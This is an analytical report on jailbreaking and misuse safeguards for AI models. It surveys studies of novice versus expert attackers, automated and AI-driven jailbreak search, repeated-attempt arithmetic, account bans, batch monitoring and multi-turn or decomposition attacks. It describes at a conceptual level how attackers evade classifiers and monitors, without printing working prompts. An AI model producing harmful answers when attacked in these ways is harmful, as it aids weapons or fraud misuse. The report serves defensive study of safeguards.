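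Suppose a jailbreaker who has never studied biology gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen. One step contains an error and the culture dies. The jailbreaker can't tell whether the instructions, the equipment or their own technique was at fault. A microbiologist would have spotted the error but might never have got past the chatbot's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute similarly warns that its expert-time figures show only that a model complied, not that the answer was accurate or that a novice could use it.

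Novices are poor judges of the answers they get. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no laboratory experience on difficult biology problems. Some worked with leading models from mid-2025 and others with only the web. When participants using the models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those using only the web.

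Zhang and colleagues also observed that plausible wrong answers often hindered people more than refusals did. After a refusal, users know to try something else, but a confident user can waste time pursuing a wrong answer. Even so, deliberate errors would not be a good safeguard, because they would also mislead legitimate researchers whose requests looked suspicious.

Models can supply much of the subject knowledge. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices with only the web scored 5.1%, and experts without AI scored 22.2%. However, the novices had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes. On a test of molecular biology methods, novices with models scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%. The models working alone scored 49.2%, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

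Evidence from practical work is less consistent. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet. In its laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a large randomised trial in a physical laboratory, found that heavier users did no better. Participants chose how much to use the models, and people who are struggling may ask more questions, so neither result settles whether more use helps. In the randomised trial, 40% of participants with access to a model never showed it an image of their work. Their four hours of training may not have been enough to teach them to use it well.

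A lack of subject knowledge is less of an obstacle in cyberattacks, because attackers can test answers by running the code. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) examined a hacking contest in which participants could use AI. Of those who rated their hacking expertise low but their AI expertise high, 64% achieved intermediate to high scores. Of those who rated both low, 85% solved one challenge or none. The ratings are self-reported and the contest didn't test jailbreaking, but the results suggest that skill with AI can make up for much of the missing subject knowledge.

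### Why layered defences demand more skill

If a model has only refusal training, an attacker only has to write a request that the model won't refuse. If the model also has classifiers, the same request must get past any that read it and produce an answer that no output classifier or internal probe will flag. The model must still be able to interpret the request, and the answer must still be useful to the attacker.

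These conditions conflict. A heavier disguise may hide a request from a classifier, but it also makes the request harder for the model to understand. Timm and colleagues allowed at most one encoding or similar transformation per attack, because chains of them tend to produce text that models can't interpret. An attacker who asks for a vaguer answer might get it past an output classifier, but the answer could then be less detailed than Cunningham and colleagues require.

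Suppose one wording in ten persuades the model, one in ten of those also gets past the classifiers, and one in ten of those that get past both produces a usable answer. Then only one wording in a thousand works. Changing the wording to fix one problem can bring back another, and the attacker often can't see which layer stopped the last attempt. An experienced red teamer may be able to guess, but a beginner has little basis for guessing.

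Davies says that his team at the Institute has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. He expects attacks to keep getting more complex wherever safeguards face dedicated adversaries. The 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected, mostly from experienced red teamers, range from single tricks to combinations of several strategies.

### Random search against an experienced red teamer

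FAR.AI's tests directly measure what experience adds. Besides the 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, Timm and colleagues tested 500 combinations that one experienced red teamer had chosen from the same techniques. Because the pools differ in size, the table shows universal jailbreaks as rates.

| Model | Random combinations | Expert's combinations | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) | 12 |
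| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | – |

The expert's advantage was twice the difference in raw counts, relative to pool size, because the expert's pool was half the size. The test's rules probably also reduced the advantage. The expert had to divide the 500 combinations about equally among 23 core strategies, the parts of a jailbreak that carry the harmful request, and did not tailor the combinations to any model or domain. The expert chose which techniques to add to each strategy, regularly including those with a good record and leaving out those that seemed unlikely to help. Random search included many techniques that made no difference or lowered the success rate. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

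Timm and colleagues then compared the two approaches' success rates in each of the five domains for Grok and Gemini, giving ten pairs. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both approaches ranked the ten targets in the same order of difficulty. The expert did best where random search had already done well, and neither approach found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. This suggests that the expert exploited the same weak points more efficiently and did not find new ones.

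However, the experiment measured skill at choosing among known techniques and gave the expert little chance to uncover new ones, because both approaches used the same 67 building blocks. The UK AI Security Institute's testers needed a different skill when they spent more than seven hours inventing a jailbreak for a well-defended system. The experiment's comparison also depends on one red teamer's choices.

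The rates suggest that software can fairly easily replace an expert's skill at choosing combinations of techniques when the model is weakly defended. At a 1.8% success rate, a random search needs about 56 combinations on average to find one universal jailbreak for Gemini, while the expert needs about two. Software can easily try the extra 54. On Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert's choices were no more successful than random ones. Random search is also not a good model of a novice, because it used a library of techniques that specialists had collected, adapted and built into software.

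### The case that unskilled attackers will be stopped

The argument that safeguards will stop unskilled attackers depends on four premises:

1. Breaking a well-defended model takes skill at jailbreaking.
2. Unskilled attackers can't learn that skill in the time they are willing to spend.
3. They can't replace it with published methods, other people's help, money or AI.
4. They can't get the same help from a less protected model.

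There is good evidence for the first premise, but only for the best-defended systems. According to Verdict, basic prompting broke safeguards immediately in the UK AI Security Institute's early tests, and even more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours and were within reach of "relatively low-skilled" people. Some systems in the Institute's later tests could still be broken with widely known tricks.

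Direct evidence on the second premise is scarce. The Institute expects that novices would need far longer than its experts, which is plausible, but it has not measured the difference.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) appears to be the only direct comparison of novice and expert jailbreakers. In it, 92 people tried to get GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, to write a fake news story. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below out of 10 and counted as novices. Experts tended to get more detailed answers and to succeed more often. Simply asking never worked, but 39 of the 46 novices tried it, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. Some novices failed completely, but others succeeded, and their approaches were more varied than those of the experts, who mostly imitated known jailbreaks. Novices also came up with a new kind of cover story that worked at least once for everyone who tried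 it.

Skill therefore helped even against a weak target, but ordinary users could often succeed without much of it. The study is little evidence of how novices would fare against current classifiers or with a more dangerous request. Its experts also rated their own skill, and people as skilled as the Institute's testers might have done much better.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants using models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, which seems to contradict the argument that skill matters. The researchers conclude that safeguards hardly hindered dangerous use of the models. But the participants were answering questions from biology tests, and a well-designed safeguard should allow some of those questions. Some participants also had experience of prompting or even red teaming. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had protected with Constitutional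 Classifiers, so the study barely tested that defence.

The study is stronger evidence against the fourth premise, because participants could switch between models from several companies. When Zhang and colleagues gave a long virology task to four models working alone, two refused most or all of the prompts. A person with access to all four could have put the same questions to the other two, which requires persistence but no skill at jailbreaking.

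### Published methods

Unskilled attackers can find plenty of ideas in published jailbreaks, but fewer attacks that still work. Timm and colleagues took most of their building blocks from research papers, public code, social media, forums and chat groups. They usually adapted a technique before using it, because developers fix the exact prompts that circulate widely. The underlying idea often still works after the fix, so someone who understands why a prompt once worked can write a new version, while someone who copies it from a forum may fail. This is consistent with the failure of all 30 public jailbreaks tried on Fable 5 with single harmful requests.

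Most people who try to jailbreak models may do little more than copy existing jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, 2025) analysed more than 2 million real conversations, including some from communities devoted to jailbreaking. Jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations on measures such as the variety of words and how far the text could be compressed. These results suggest that few people attempt anything elaborate. They are weak evidence for Creo's interpretation that human ingenuity limits what attackers can do, because a short, simple message can take an expert days to find.

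AI can now do some of the work of adapting jailbreaks. *Paper2Skill* (November 2026) describes a system that turned 30 published jailbreak studies into reusable instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then wrote attacks suited to particular harmful requests, which the researchers tried on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models responded differently to the same set of attacks. A user of such a system wouldn't need to read or understand the studies, which makes it much easier to turn a published idea into an attack. The ideas would still have to be good enough for the target model.

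### Help from others and purchase

A jailbreak that takes great skill to find can take almost none to use. All 28 jailbreaks collected by Zhu and colleagues work as templates into which a user puts a request, in some cases after encoding it, and none requires another AI model. An expert could therefore pass one on without teaching the recipient anything about how safeguards work. Anthropic's draft scale gives public methods the highest score for discoverability, and gives zero to methods that take months of specialist work or stay confidential with a trusted reporter.

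People who are skilled at jailbreaking may not want to help criminals. PsyPost describes interviews with red teamers who attacked models out of curiosity, personal interest or ethical concern, and none of them expressed a desire to cause harm. They described jailbreaking as a hands-on craft of trial and error, which supports the idea that a newcomer can't learn it just by reading a list of techniques. But people like these might still post a universal jailbreak template online without knowing what others will ask with it.

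Someone who can't find a free jailbreak could try to buy one. A seller who can beat the best-defended models has a legal alternative, since Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. An exclusive buyer would presumably have to pay more than that, which an attacker with a few thousand dollars couldn't afford. A jailbreak sold to many buyers could be much cheaper, but the developer would have more traffic in which to spot it. Buyers would also have trouble judging quality, because a seller can show that the model answers without showing that the answers are right. These points are inferred from the incentives, not from observed sales, and jailbreaks for weaker models could be cheap.

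### AI systems that search for attacks

An AI attacker may be the most complete substitute for human skill, because it can write attacks, read the responses and revise its approach on its own. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models general instructions and let them talk to nine target models without further supervision. The paper reports a 97.14% success rate across all combinations of attacker and target, and concludes that AI makes jailbreaking inexpensive and accessible to non-experts.

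That percentage probably overstates what one attacker could do to one target. The test used 70 harmful requests, and 97.14% is 68 of them, which suggests that a request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a harmful answer. Someone with one AI attacker and one well-defended target could succeed far less often.

Results vary widely by target. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), an attacker based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded on 97.5% of requests to GPT-4o, matching expert human red teamers. Against the more robust Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best AI attacker succeeded on 60.5%. Both targets are now old, and Anthropic's later automated red teamer got Fable 5 to complete only 5% of its shorter cyber tasks.

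*RedDarwin* (October 2026) shows how far AI can improve existing jailbreaks by repeatedly revising them. Of 15 methods based on role-play, persuasion or manipulation of context, 14 became more successful on average across four target models. The 15 methods' average success rate rose from 18% to about 60% on two of the targets and from 43% to 75% on a third. On the hardest target, the average rose only from 7% to 15%, but one method went from 0% to 78%, and someone looking for a jailbreak needs only one that works.

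*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reported that skilled people still had an advantage over AI in attacking complex defences. Its evidence includes a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which people attacked AI agents. Competitors could watch the agents' reasoning and actions, which gave them more feedback than an ordinary user would get. AI has advanced a great deal since, so the size of any remaining advantage is uncertain.

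An unskilled person also needs a model that will carry out the attack and is capable enough to succeed. Anyone can cheaply remove the refusals from an open-weight model, but that model may not be capable enough. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), who tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, warn that attacks modelled on human red teaming may stop working once the target is more capable than the attacker. The person could instead use one frontier model to break another, but would first have to get the attacking model to help.

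## Repeated attempts, automation and monitoring

An attacker with little skill and no capable AI helper can still repeat a request that was refused. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request may be refused the first time and answered the fifth. Each attempt costs very little, and software can make thousands of them. The attacker's chances depend on whether later attempts are as likely to succeed as the first, and on how soon the developer notices.

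### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose every attempt has the same probability of success, *p*, whatever happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is what remains:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The single-attempt rates below come from Gray Swan's November 2026 reports on two models. The formula gives the other columns.

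| Model and type of weapon | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

For chemical weapons, a jailbreak becomes more likely than not after 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. A single attempt is about a quarter as likely to succeed on Astra as on Neon, which helps against someone who gives up after ten attempts but much less against someone who makes 100.

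Gray Swan writes its own test requests and keeps them private so developers can't train on them. It draws its attacks from its public contests. The tests include single messages and longer conversations, so ten attempts may take many more than ten messages.

### Why a second attempt may be worth less than the first

An average success rate of 1.4% could mean that every pairing of a request with an attack has a 1.4% chance of working, or that 1.4% of pairings work every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a pairing that has failed never helps, so an attacker has to change the attack or the request to succeed.

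Most real cases probably lie in between, with a few easy pairings and many hard ones. The table compares the three situations, all with the same average success rate of 1.4% on the first attempt.

| How the chances are spread | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pairing has the same chance | 13% | 76% | Almost 100% |
| A few pairings are easy and many are hard | 12% | 46% | 76% |
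| 1.4% always work and the rest never do | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The first two rows are almost the same at ten attempts but differ widely at 100, so a short test can't show which situation a developer is in.

The middle row is an invented example, but it uses a method from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They describe the spread of chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. (The example uses α = 0.4 and β ≈ 28.) For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests that have succeeded is then approximately

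1 − *C* / *N*ᵅ

where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so extra attempts help slowly. Feng and colleagues state this relationship the wrong way round at one point in their discussion, but their formula is clear. With α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts eventually removes about 60% of the remaining failures each time.

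This explains a pattern that researchers noticed in 2024. John Hughes and colleagues found that attack success rose with the number of attempts along a smooth curve called a power law. Another team found the same pattern when models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines whether this pattern should be expected. If a single request has a fixed chance of success on each attempt, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks much faster than a power law. But across many requests, the easy ones succeed early, so the average failure rate increasingly reflects the hard ones and falls more slowly.

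Feng and colleagues checked their method by making up to 1,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests. One attack, which makes small random changes to the text of a request, succeeded on 83% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini within 200 attempts and 93% within 1,000. A second attack, which uses a model trained to write jailbreaks, succeeded more often on the first attempt, so a test limited to one attempt per request would have rated it the more dangerous. It fell behind by the fifteenth attempt and reached only 67% after 200 attempts and 75% after 1,000.

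It is also hard to predict the success rate over many attempts from a short test. A straightforward method is to estimate each request's chance of success from 100 attempts and put it into the simple formula. For the first attack, this predicted 77% success after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure was 93%. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, its estimated chance is zero, so the formula predicts it will never succeed, even though its true chance might be one in 300. Across all the combinations Feng and colleagues tested, this method was off by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for theirs.

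Human attackers violate the independence assumption in the other direction, because they learn from earlier attempts. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and got 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. If every message had the same chance, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, got any, though many of the others may have sent a few messages and left. Those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, presumably because a method that works once tends to work again.

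### How quickly success rises in practice

Some of the clearest measurements of how repeated attempts raise an attacker's success rate come from prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. These results don't measure how hard the same models are to jailbreak. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. The last column shows what the simple formula predicts from the first result.

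| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100. The failure rate fell from 66% after ten attempts to 37% after 100. If another tenfold increase reduced it by the same proportion, a series of 1,000 attempts would succeed about 79% of the time, though this is a rough extrapolation from two points.

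Opus 4.6 shows a similar slowdown. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% by the 24th. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The model's task and access can therefore matter more than the number of attempts.

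A safeguard that stops most attempts can still fail completely when attackers keep trying. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts, or one in 29, during a month-long contest in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. The contest covered 22 models and 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, with about 1,900 attempts for each combination. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) gives an overall attack success rate of 100% in Gray Swan's agent contests, although only about one chat in 25 produced a violation.

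Repeating a harmful request can work even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. With one answer per request, none of their three automated graders counted any successes. When the researchers generated 100 answers per request at the default randomness setting, the graders reported success on 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests. A researcher who read the answers informally put the figure at about 42%.

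The grader behind the 100% result only checked whether an answer contained a standard refusal phrase, so many incoherent answers counted as successes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that choosing the best of many answers amplifies a grader's mistakes. FAR.AI's graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers. The formula for repeated attempts implies that graders with that error rate would flag at least one of 100 harmless answers to the same request 90% of the time. The measured success rate can therefore rise steeply with more attempts even if the model never gives a harmful answer. A person can catch these errors with little work by reading the one answer per request that the grader counted as a success.

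Even by the lower estimates, a model that refused every request when each was tried once gave harmful answers to nearly half of them within 100 tries. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make such answers rare without ruling them out. Their evidence comes from an old model with no classifiers, so the numbers don't transfer to current systems. Safety training probably has the same effect on those systems, though, because a hosted model with a 1.4% break rate also refuses nearly every time.

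Revising an attack helps more than repeating it, but the gains can level off quickly. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, used automated tools to attack three of Anthropic's models, including Fable 5. Fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. Most of these jailbreaks took only one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little. A possible explanation is that this kind of attack works easily for some requests and not at all for the rest.

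An attacker's chances can also change without the attacker doing anything. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now regularly repeats its test of 542 biology prompts. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' results stayed about the same, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. That change helped legitimate users, but a similar drop in refusals of dangerous prompts would help an attacker who tried again a month later.

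### The automated attack of February 2026

AI4I's tools stopped making progress after a few rewrites, but a more specialised program can keep improving for hundreds of thousands of attempts. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports universal jailbreaks against two of the best-defended systems then in use. Once it was running, the software found them without human help, and the only feedback it received was whether the system had blocked each request.

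| Target | Cost | Queries | Average score | Best score in 50 tries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | About $330 | 660,000 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| The same, with basic prompting added | – | – | 68% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | About $210 | 800,000 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how much of the expected technical detail appeared in answers to questions about biological misuse that the software had not used to develop the attack. Once the attack existed, asking each question 50 times raised the scores by 12 to 19 percentage points. Repetition alone could not have produced the attack, because random guessing failed even against basic classifiers in the Institute's tests.

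Skill and time were much larger obstacles than money. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. The attack targets only the classifier, so the testers had to combine it with a separate, human-written jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals. They describe that part as much easier.

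It is at least as important that Anthropic and OpenAI had exempted the Institute's accounts from bans. An ordinary customer who repeatedly triggered a classifier would probably have lost their account long before the search finished. The result shows what a skilled team can do to a classifier when nobody intervenes, but Anthropic designed its system for less skilled attackers with smaller budgets.

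Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. Both companies received the results before publication and developed countermeasures. The Institute withheld the code, the attack text and some details of the method. Anthropic's classifier alone was still vulnerable to this type of attack in the tests that Zhu and colleagues published in May.

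### What bans do to the odds

On an ordinary account, a failed attempt may also end the attack. Let *b* be the chance that a failure leads to a ban. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- It succeeds, with probability *p*.
- It fails and the developer closes the account, with probability (1 − *p*)*b*.
- It fails and the attacker can try again, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

The third outcome puts the attacker back where they started, so only the first two decide how the story ends. The chance of success before a ban, *A*, is the first as a share of the two together:

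*A* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With *p* = 1.4% and *b* = 5%, this is 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.0493), or 22%. Without bans, an attacker with the same constant chance would succeed eventually. The table uses Gray Swan's rates for chemical weapons and invented values of *b*.

| Chance of a ban after each failure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 86% |
| 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 20% | 7% | 23% |
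| 50% | 3% | 11% |

Bans are much more effective when the other safeguards are good. With 100 attempts and no risk of a ban, the attacker would probably break either model. With a 20% chance of a ban after each failure, the attacker is more than three times as likely to succeed against Neon as against Astra. Attackers fail many times against a strong classifier, and each failure gives the developer another chance to stop them.

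Account bans add the most cost to automated attacks, because these attacks fail so often. If half of the 660,000 queries in the Institute's attack had triggered a warning, and each warning had carried a 5% chance of a ban, the attacker would have lost about 16,500 accounts. At a hypothetical price of $20 each, replacing them would have cost $330,000, a thousand times the cost of the queries. Even if only one warning in a thousand had led to a ban, the attacker would have lost 330 accounts, worth $6,600.

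An attacker can avoid some of this risk by practising on another company's model or on their own computer, where the developer's monitors can't detect failures. Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of successful attacks on one AI agent also work on others. An attack with a 15% chance of working would have a 78% chance of succeeding before a ban on a system with a 5% ban risk. The transfer rates come from contests on agents, and may be lower for jailbreaks aimed at the best classifiers.

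Bans also protect against an attacker who has found a working jailbreak but needs more than one answer. If each harmful answer has a 5% chance of being detected, the attacker has a 36% chance of getting 20 answers undetected.

### Getting another account

The 22% chance applies to one account. If the attacker can open another after every ban, and the company doesn't connect them, ten accounts give a 92% chance of success. On average, the attacker would need four or five accounts and 71 attempts. The number of attempts is the same as without bans, so the bans add only the price and trouble of opening more accounts. At $20 each, the accounts would total about $90 on average.

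Enforcement therefore depends heavily on recognising people who return. Let *L* be the chance that, after banning an account, the company identifies the person behind it and keeps them out permanently. By the same reasoning as before, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is *A* / (*A* + (1 − *A*)*L*). If *A* is 22%, the attacker's chance of success is 74% when *L* is 10% and 36% when *L* is 50%.

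A company might link accounts through payment details, phone numbers, devices, network addresses or similarities in what the users write. None of these proves that the accounts belong to the same person. Students at a university may share a network, and members of a family may share a bank card. A business that builds an app on a model may also send thousands of customers' messages through a single account. Closing that account because of one attacker would cut off all the customers, but leaving it open would let the attacker continue, with their messages mixed in with everyone else's.

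Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. If every user had to show an official document, a banned person would need to borrow, buy or steal someone else's identity. But the company would hold a record connecting real names to private conversations, some of them about health or legal trouble, and people without the right documents would lose access. A company can reduce both problems by asking for identification only from users who want help in sensitive fields. OpenAI's programmes for vetted cyber defenders and life scientists work roughly this way.

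An attacker banned by one company can still try other companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes persistence as a race between three outcomes: the attacker gives up, attracts enough attention to get caught, or finds a model weak enough to break. Better enforcement at one company makes the attacker more likely to get caught there, but it can also send them to a competitor sooner.

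### Wrongful bans

Banning people at the first sign of misuse would stop most attackers, but it would also ban many ordinary users. Anthropic's production classifiers for weapons topics refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic in testing. At that rate, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages a month would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm that month. If each false alarm carried a 5% chance of a ban, about 2.5% of such users would lose their accounts every month, or roughly 25,000 out of a million.

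Closing an account only after several alarms, such as five in a month, works much better. If false alarms are spread randomly among users, only about 170 of the million would reach five. An attacker whose every failure raises an alarm would get five attempts, with a 7% chance of success against Astra's chemical safeguards. Compared with a rule that gives each alarm a 5% chance of triggering a ban, this one cuts wrongful bans by more than 99% and the attacker's chance of success by about two thirds.

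The calculation is too favorable to the company, because false alarms fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. A virologist with a false alarm on one message in 20 would reach five false alarms within about 100 messages. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude blocked requests from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. These blocks didn't close their accounts, but a rule that only counted alarms could have locked them out when they most needed help. A wide safety margin like the one Anthropic gave Fable 5 makes the problem worse, because an alarm is then weaker evidence that the user means harm.

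This is a good reason to separate blocking from banning. A blocked request delays a legitimate user by a few minutes, so a company can tolerate a classifier with a fairly high false positive rate. Someone who loses an account can lose their work, so a ban should require stronger evidence, a person who reads the conversation in context, and a way to appeal. But human review takes time and exposes private messages to staff, and a company with millions of alarms can't have people review them all.

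### Batch-level monitoring

Counting alarms on one account is a simple form of batch-level monitoring. A student might ask a single question about toxins that gets blocked, but 50 blocked questions that differ by a few words are harder to explain innocently, whether they come from one account or from 50 accounts opened in the same week. The monitor can use these failed attempts to detect an attack even if every successful message looks harmless.

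UK AISI recommends this type of defence against its own automated attack. It expects that stopping the attack by improving the classifier alone may be very difficult, because the method can search for a new weakness after each repair. But the search needs a great many queries, which a monitor can look for. Under the five-alarm rule, if half of the queries raised an alarm, each account could make about eight before it risked a ban. At that rate, 660,000 queries would take more than 80,000 accounts, and opening that many would create another pattern to detect.

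A patient person working by hand is harder to catch, because someone who stops after four alarms each month never breaks the five-alarm rule. At that pace, the average of 71 attempts needed to break Astra's chemical safeguards would take about a year and a half, or less than two months with ten accounts that the company fails to link. The company could count alarms over a longer period, but it would have to keep users' data longer and would accumulate more false alarms against legitimate researchers. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Fable 5 would allow a monthly count of full conversations, but a yearly count would require a separate record of the alarms.

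Developers and outside experts broadly agree that monitoring should supplement classifiers. Anthropic lists offline monitoring and access controls among the safeguards on Fable 5. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring gives stronger protection than relying on one of them. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) treats monitoring and access control as the two main safeguards that developers apply at deployment.

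Monitoring is agreed to be useful, but it's unclear how well it works. Three numbers would help: the share of attack campaigns that a company catches, the number of attempts an attacker makes before being caught, and the number of harmless users who lose access. The Institute's February attack doesn't provide the first two, because the accounts it used were exempt from enforcement. The May tests by Zhu and colleagues don't provide them either, because they measured whether individual exchanges got past a classifier. OpenAI detected and stopped operators who were extracting its models' reasoning, but outsiders can't tell how much the operators obtained first.

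In most published red teaming, the testers can fail thousands of times without losing their accounts, so their results may overstate what an ordinary customer could do, particularly with automated tools. A more realistic test would have red teamers buy ordinary accounts and keep the monitoring staff unaware of the exercise. The testers could then report how many accounts they lost as well as how many jailbreaks they found.

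## How safeguards fare in long conversations

Most of the attacks described so far take only one message or a few. But people can also talk to a chatbot for hours, spread a project over weeks of separate chats, or give an AI agent a task with hundreds of steps. A safeguard that can detect an attack in one of these settings may miss it in another, so anyone claiming that safeguards weaken over time needs to specify the setting.

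### Three kinds of prolonged interaction

Someone who wants to get a remote job under a false identity could try to persuade a chatbot to help in one long conversation. They could also ask for a cover letter in one chat and for answers to interview questions in another, without mentioning the false identity in either. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses this case as an example of a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and combines the answers elsewhere. Or the person could give the whole task to an agent that fills in forms and sends emails.

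| Kind of interaction | Safeguards that can follow it | Safeguards that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | The model itself; a classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation | A filter that reads one message at a time |
| A task split across conversations | Batch-level monitoring or a memory of earlier chats, if the developer can link them | The model, and any classifier that starts afresh with each chat |
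| A long agent task | The model; a monitor that reads the agent's actions and their results | A filter that reads only what the user types |

These kinds of attack can overlap. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes attacks in which an outside agent rather than the user splits up the task and sends the pieces to different tools and other agents, so that none of them receives the whole task.

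### What length does for each side

A language model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far, so earlier messages can change how it responds to a later one. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this on successful multi-turn attacks in *Not All Turns Matter*. They deleted one earlier exchange and had the model answer the attacker's unchanged last message again. In 47.1% of cases, the new answer was no longer harmful. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because models write partly at random, but the result suggests that the earlier exchanges often helped the attacks succeed.

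A long conversation also lets an attacker spread a harmful aim over messages that look harmless on their own, so a filter that checks them one by one finds little to flag. Training may add to the problem, since developers can produce short examples of harmful requests much more easily than realistic conversations of 200 messages. A model may have learned to refuse a blunt request at the start of a chat without learning to refuse the same request after an hour of friendly discussion.

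But a long conversation also gives the safeguards more evidence. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can connect a question about locks with an earlier remark about a neighbour's holiday. Each message is also another chance to detect the attack.

The model may also detect where the conversation is heading. When He and colleagues deleted exchanges from failed attacks, 5.9% of the deletions made the attack succeed, which suggests that something in the deleted exchange had made the model more likely to refuse. Attacks on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rarely succeeded after an early refusal, while attacks on the weaker Qwen2.5-7B often recovered from one.

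### The attacks of 2024

Research in 2024 established the idea that conversations are a weak point. Microsoft researchers introduced Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Anthropic researchers found that a model became more likely to answer a harmful question after a long prompt showed it many invented examples of an assistant answering such questions. The second attack needs a long prompt but not a real conversation. Everything can arrive in one message, so a classifier that reads the message has a lot of evidence to use.

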